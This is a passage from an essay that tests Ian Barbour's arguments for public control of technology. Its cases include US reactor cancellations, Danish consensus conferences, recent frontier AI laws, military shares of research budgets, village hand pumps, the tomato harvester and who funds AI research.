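| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About half |
| Difficulty raising capital | 44, including 5 for this reason alone |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37, always with other reasons |
| Other sources of power became cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused to certify the plant | 6 |

Public opposition appears directly only in the last row, where it was one of several grounds for refusal, along with low demand and high cost. Demand probably mattered most. According to the American Physical Society, electricity sales grew by 7.5 percent a year from 1963 to 1973 and by 2.6 percent a year over the next two decades. Demand doubles in under ten years at the first rate and in 27 at the second, so a utility that had ordered reactors based on the old forecast no longer needed many of them.

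The timing of reactor cancellations also counts against Barbour, because the industry was in serious trouble well before the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. According to Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973.

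Still, opposition and cost were linked. The Energy Information Administration thought regulation alone was not enough reason to cancel a plant, but that it could lengthen construction and raise costs until cancellation made sense. If protesters helped bring about stricter rules, some of their influence is included in the rows on capital and regulation. Nobody can say how much, because operating reactors had also revealed many unforeseen safety problems, and some of the new rules would have come without the protests.

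The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how opponents could use a licensing rule against a nuclear plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required an approved evacuation plan before it would license a plant. Suffolk County refused to take part in one, and Shoreham never entered commercial service, although its owner had finished building it. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), by the Office of Technology Assessment, lists growing public opposition among the financial risks facing utilities, along with uncertain demand, very high capital costs, operating problems and regulation. The office did not consider all of these risks inherent in the technology, since enough utilities had built reactors at acceptable cost. The GAO's account of the 1970s likewise puts recession, high interest rates and falling demand first, followed by new safety rules and then an accident that hardened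 public opposition.

Barbour seems to have overstated his case for the United States. Weak demand and high costs would probably have stopped most of the orders even without public opposition, though opposition made it much harder for the industry to recover. His claim fits parts of Europe better. Austrians voted narrowly in 1978 against opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and Italy shut its reactors after referendums in 1987. But France kept building through years of protest, so "almost all" is too strong.

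Whether the opponents were right is a separate question. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* quotes a *New Republic* writer who blamed Democrats' "irrational fear" of nuclear power for contributing to environmental destruction. This is Florman's worry about erratic politics, and it has some merit, because coal smoke kills people every year without any accident. Barbour objected to coal too and favored conservation and renewable energy. But people who block a reactor cannot choose what replaces it, and the Energy Information Administration counted coal businesses among the possible opponents of nuclear plants. It also judged that many of the cancelled reactors would have been worth finishing, mainly because they would have replaced oil and gas.

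Protests, lawsuits and siting disputes let citizens oppose a single plant, usually after a company has committed itself, but this falls far short of redirecting technology. Delay also costs money, and regulators most often made electricity customers and taxpayers, rather than investors, bear the bulk of the cost of abandoned plants.

### The Danish consensus conference

Danish officials developed a method that involves citizens earlier and gives them time to learn. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body set up by parliament in the mid-1980s, held its first consensus conference in 1987. The organizers choose about fourteen volunteers who have no special knowledge of the subject and who vary in age, sex, education, occupation and home region. The panel spends two weekends reading background papers and deciding which questions it wants answered. It also helps choose which experts to invite.

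The conference itself is public and lasts three or four days. The experts answer the panel's questions, and the panel then cross-examines them. The citizens then withdraw to write a report together, often through the night. The experts may correct factual errors in the report but not change its opinions. The panel presents the report to the press and members of parliament.

Some of these reports influenced policy. After the 1987 conference, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture, parliament declined to fund work on animals under a national biotechnology program. After a 1989 conference on irradiating food to preserve it, parliament decided against general use of the technique but allowed it for dried spices. The method also gives a practical answer to the question Barbour left open, because the panel watches experts who disagree answer one another and does not have to settle the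 science alone.

Critics have complained that the participants in such exercises do not represent the public, that governments make no commitment to follow them, and that organizers separate technical matters from other issues. The first complaint is true of a panel of fourteen. Even if the organizers picked members at random, about 23 percent of panels (0.9^14) would include nobody who holds a view shared by one person in ten. In practice the members are volunteers, who are probably more interested in politics than their neighbors.

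Levidow (2022) accepts that these criticisms may be accurate but thinks they assume a simplistic model of direct democracy, in which a truly representative group could guide the government's decisions. This defense is fair if the panel's role is to advise, because a parliament does not need a perfect sample to learn which worries fourteen careful people still have after two weekends of reading and a day of questioning. The complaint about influence is harder to dismiss, because a government that is free to ignore a panel will tend to listen when it already agrees. The board had earned an international reputation, as the OTA had, but the Danish government still ended its state funding in 2011. The board continued as an independent foundation.

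### AI laws and public deliberation

Several governments now regulate the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

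The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The California and New York laws define large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine costs such a company less than 0.2 percent of its revenue.

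These laws only partly meet Barbour's demand for public regulation. Under the state laws, a developer writes its own safety framework and needs no license to release a model, whereas the NRC could refuse to let a reactor run. Regulatory capture is also a danger, because most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Whistleblower protection and outside audits should help, as long as auditors do not come to depend on the companies they audit.

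The laws do less for participation. Citizens can read what a company intends in its published framework, but the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in a survey of the debates over its own founding, had already concluded that participation means more than access to reports and data. The European Commission did consult widely on the code of practice that helps developers comply with its Act. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from more than 1,000 participants, but these were mostly companies, academics and organized groups, the same kinds of participants that had filled the OTA's advisory panels.

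Taiwan came closer to the Danish model in March 2024, when its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people and chose 447 volunteers to discuss online scams, including advertisements with AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. They met by video in small groups and supported requiring platforms to verify advertisers' identities. A law passed that July included such a requirement. The participants discussed only one harmful use of AI and had no say over what AI developers build.

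OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should answer contentious requests. It compared their judgments with its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and changed parts of the document where the two differed. Participants therefore had some influence on the product's design, which Barbour wanted and the four laws do not provide for. But they answered separately, without being able to question experts or one another, so the process was closer to a survey than a deliberation. OpenAI also chose the questions and decided which answers to accept.

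## Redirecting research: military spending, farming and computers

Suffolk County kept the Shoreham reactor from running, but only after its owner had built it. Barbour wanted the public to have influence much earlier, when governments and companies decide what to research. In *Views of Technology* he writes that the goals of research largely follow the goals of institutions, such as profit, growth and bureaucratic power. If he is right, a legislature that only regulates finished products is choosing among technologies developed mostly to serve those institutions' goals.

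He had held a version of this view for more than thirty years. In *Christianity and the Scientist*, Barbour (1960) was not surprised that the US Atomic Energy Commission played down the danger of fallout from nuclear tests and opposed talks on a test ban, since its main job was to develop hydrogen bombs. He thought neither the commission nor the Defense Department was interested in ending tests, and he relayed a suggestion for a separate National Peace Agency to study how to detect secret explosions.

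The Defense Department itself paid for much of that research through Vela, a program that began in 1959 and helped equip more than a hundred seismograph stations around the world. But it did so while the White House was negotiating a test ban. Elected leaders had changed what a military agency needed to find out, which is roughly what Barbour hoped politics could do.

### How much research was military?

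Barbour complained that more than two-thirds of the US federal research and development budget went to military purposes, diverting expertise from environmental problems and urgent human needs. His claim matches official figures for the mid-1980s. The military share rose from about half in 1980 to a little over two-thirds at the height of the Reagan buildup, then fell to about 60 percent by 1993, when his book came out.

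The figure is easy to misread, because roughly nine-tenths of the Pentagon's share paid for developing and testing weapons. The military share of research alone was much smaller. Barbour's point about expertise still largely holds, since engineers who test missiles are not designing water pumps.

A bigger difficulty is that civilian needs did not automatically gain when military research shrank, because someone still had to win the argument for funding them. After the Cold War, Congress used much of the savings to reduce the deficit. The largest later increase in civilian research funding came in medicine, when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. Barbour would have approved of medical research, but public spending on energy research had meanwhile declined.

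In the 2025 budget request, the Defense Department received about 46 percent of the roughly $200 billion for federal research and development. Nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy brought the military share close to half. The government now leaves out some late-stage weapons development that it used to count, so the military share has fallen less since the 1980s than it appears. For 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half and the National Institutes of Health by about 40 percent. Congress rejected most of both cuts, so legislators can still decide where public research money goes.

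That money matters less than it did, however. In the mid-1980s the federal government paid for a little under half of all American research and development, so military work took about 30 percent of the national total. The government now pays for less than a fifth, and companies pay for about three-quarters.

### Pumps, wells and tomatoes

Pacey's example of imported diesel pumps, which villagers in South Asia could not keep running, shows that research aimed at a need can still fail to meet it. Barbour's remedy is appropriate technology, meaning fairly cheap tools of intermediate scale that local people can run and repair. He argues that industrial countries developed their machines when capital and resources were abundant, and so designed them to save labor. Poor countries have many workers and little capital, and they need technologies that create jobs in villages and small towns. Barbour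 wanted engineers to use the best science available for these different goals, not to return to primitive methods.

Hand pumps are a good test of this idea because they are among the smallest and simplest pumps. In 1974 UNICEF found that about three-quarters of the hand pumps on India's newly drilled village wells were out of order. Many were cast-iron copies of Western pumps meant for one farm family, but whole villages were using them. UNICEF, Indian officials and an Indian engineering company then developed a sturdier steel pump, the India Mark II, from a design by mechanics in Maharashtra. Indian factories made more than a million. Repairs still required a trained crew with special tools, so engineers later produced a version that villagers could mostly maintain themselves.

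The Mark II supports Barbour's views on local manufacture and repair, but it also needed national standards, factory inspections and powerful rigs to drill through hard rock. Barbour allowed for this, since he favored a mixture of large and intermediate-scale technologies.

Even a small, local and popular technology can need assessment. In Bangladesh, families and aid agencies sank millions of cheap, shallow wells with hand pumps that local people could easily maintain. In the 1990s scientists found that many of the wells drew water with high levels of natural arsenic, an invisible danger that put tens of millions of people at risk.

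Barbour's evidence on farming was mixed too. Gerhart points out in *Thinking Toward a Future* that one might expect families who own their farms to take better care of the soil than absentee owners do. Barbour reported studies in which 41 percent of small landowners plowed in a way that conserves soil, compared with 51 percent of absentee landlords. Other studies found 40 percent more erosion on rented land than on owner-farmed land. He still believed education would work better on farmers who lived close to the land, but concluded that both groups needed regulations or incentives.

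The Gifford Lectures contents list shows that he also devoted part of his farming chapter to "Agribusiness and Research Priorities". The best-known American dispute over this concerned the mechanical tomato harvester. Engineers at the University of California, a public university, developed the machine, and breeders there produced a tomato tough enough to survive it. Only large farms could afford the harvester, so the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Farm workers lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Defenders argued that growers faced a labor shortage after Congress ended a program for Mexican farm workers in 1964, and that the machine kept tomatoes cheap.

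Advocates for farm workers and small farmers sued the university in 1979, arguing that Congress had intended some of the research money it provided to help family farms. In 1987 a judge ordered the university to consider small farmers when it chose projects, but an appeals court overturned the order two years later. The case shows why Barbour wanted legislators to set such goals explicitly.

Legislators would then have to decide what counts as a need. Shinn thought this was harder than Barbour admitted, because societies turn luxuries into necessities. Nobody needed a refrigerator until millions of people moved into cities far from their food. Barbour answered that he gave priority to "basic needs" such as food and health, which are conditions for life. When asked whether he wanted a world without flowers, he said he didn't, but he could do without carnations grown for export on land that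 used to feed Colombians. Giving priority to basic needs settles the easy cases, but Shinn's example of the telephone is harder, because a family without one could by then barely take part in economic life. Computers were about to become necessary in the same way.

### Computers and artificial intelligence

Barbour thought justice required giving the "information-poor" access to modern computers, according to the Gifford Lectures summary. When he published the book, fewer than a quarter of American households owned a computer. Nearly all now have a computer or a smartphone, mainly because prices fell. Congress also helped in 1996 by creating a subsidy for internet connections in schools and libraries.

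Access to a computer gives its user very little say over how companies design it. Barbour's first chapter cites a study of three computerized industries in Britain in which women worked as low-paid operators while only men understood and controlled the equipment. Gerhart notes that he recommended computer literacy groups and support networks for women in the short term and an end to the bias in the long term. She thought he should have explained how the first would lead to the second. Her criticism is fair, since a woman can become very good with a computer without gaining any influence over the people who buy it.

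His computer chapter also has sections on data banks and privacy, military computers, and the progress and prospects of artificial intelligence. In his survey of attitudes to technology, he lists electronic surveillance among the critics' complaints. He also reports a hope among technology's supporters that citizens would vote in instant referendums by telephone. Both concern public control, because a government can use the same network to learn what citizens want or to monitor what they do.

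The early history of AI fits his claim about institutions well. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, was the main funder of the leading American AI laboratories from the 1960s. In 1983 it began the Strategic Computing program, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. Its planners chose military targets: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Researchers missed many of these targets.

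### What Barbour asked of scientists and engineers

In 1960 Barbour urged scientists to help shape public policy as government advisers, through professional societies or as ordinary citizens. He also warned them that they tended to be naive about politics. They often assumed that a logical proposal was enough to solve a problem, and they seldom recognized that groups have different interests and must bargain. One physicist had advised that "we should replace violence with intelligence".

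The fallout dispute showed Barbour how values can enter a calculation. Critics of nuclear testing said continued tests would cause 10,000 new cases of leukemia a year. Defenders, using the same estimate, said the number of cases would rise by only half of 1 percent. A scientist who gives the public only one figure is taking a side, so Barbour's argument implies that scientists should give both and be open about their political assumptions.

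Scientists can also refuse to do the work. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, the company's work helping the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. The employees had influence for several years, but it depended on a company policy that managers could change. This is a good reason to agree with Barbour that the responsibility of scientists should add to public control, not replace it.

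### Can governments choose research well?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists need no planner to coordinate them, because they choose their own problems and judge one another's work by shared standards. Barbour took this argument seriously, remarking that nobody directed Newton's work or told Mendel to discover the laws of heredity. He also knew that political control had badly damaged Soviet biology when the state backed the crank theories of Trofim Lysenko.

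Barbour thought the public should settle the general direction of research, for example by allotting federal funds, while scientists should administer the money with as little political pressure as possible. Rice research in the 1960s shows that this can work. Two American foundations and the Philippine government set up an institute to raise rice yields in Asia and left the method to its breeders, who released a very productive variety in 1966. Critics later complained that the variety favored farmers who could afford fertilizer and irrigation, which is a criticism of the goal the funders chose.

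Barbour's own priorities in 1960 show how hard it is to choose the direction of research. He questioned whether color television was a top priority and criticized the space program as driven mainly by military advantage and pride. He also wanted the United States to take a stronger lead in developing nuclear power around the world, and noted that researchers had done relatively little on solar energy. Thirty years later he called nuclear energy a prime example of a vulnerable, centralized technology. By then satellites had become the first important market for solar cells, so the space program he had wanted to cut had helped solar energy, which he came to prefer.

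Barbour's best reply, reconstructed from his wider argument, is that governments cannot avoid choosing which research to fund. A government that spends two-thirds of its research budget on defense already has a research policy. It can reduce the harm from mistakes by supporting several approaches to each need and reviewing them as evidence comes in. Government policy also helped solar power after its use on satellites, since Japan, Germany and others paid for research and subsidized installation long before solar panels could compete on price. I think this reply succeeds against the claim that politics should stay out of research, but it gives no reason to expect legislators to choose well.

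### Who pays for AI research?

Governments now have much less influence over AI than DARPA had in the 1960s. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely on data centers and computer chips, though much of this capacity serves customers rather than research. OpenAI alone reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. The US government's civilian agencies requested about $3.3 billion for AI research for fiscal 2025, so OpenAI was spending at about four times that rate.

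Dedicated funds for safety research are far smaller. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical work on AI safety, and the UK AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The companies also do safety research but rarely publish what it costs. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of very capable AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and one of the team's leaders said on leaving that safety had taken second place to products.

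One proposal to redirect AI research is the National AI Research Resource, which would give American university researchers computing power, data and models they could not otherwise afford. A federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill in 2025 to make the program permanent. The program follows Barbour's division of labor fairly closely, since the government pays and researchers propose the projects. But its annual cost would be only about 0.1 percent of what the four companies spent on capital projects in 2025. The pilot also relies partly on computing donated by technology companies, which is a problem if research goals follow those of the funder.

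A public budget of this size cannot change the general course of frontier AI, but it can pay for work that companies have little reason to do, such as independent tests of their models. Project Vela is an encouraging precedent. Its research on detecting nuclear explosions cost far less than the bombs and made a test ban easier to verify.

Governments also influence private research through the tax system. Barbour observed that many technologies are large partly because of subsidies, tax policies and credit policies, and this applies to AI too. In 2025 Congress let companies immediately deduct the full cost of domestic research and of much of their equipment, and many American states exempt data centers from sales tax. Legislators could make some of these benefits depend on safety research or on access for outside testers. Barbour did not propose this, but such conditions would affect far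 more AI spending than a research grant can.
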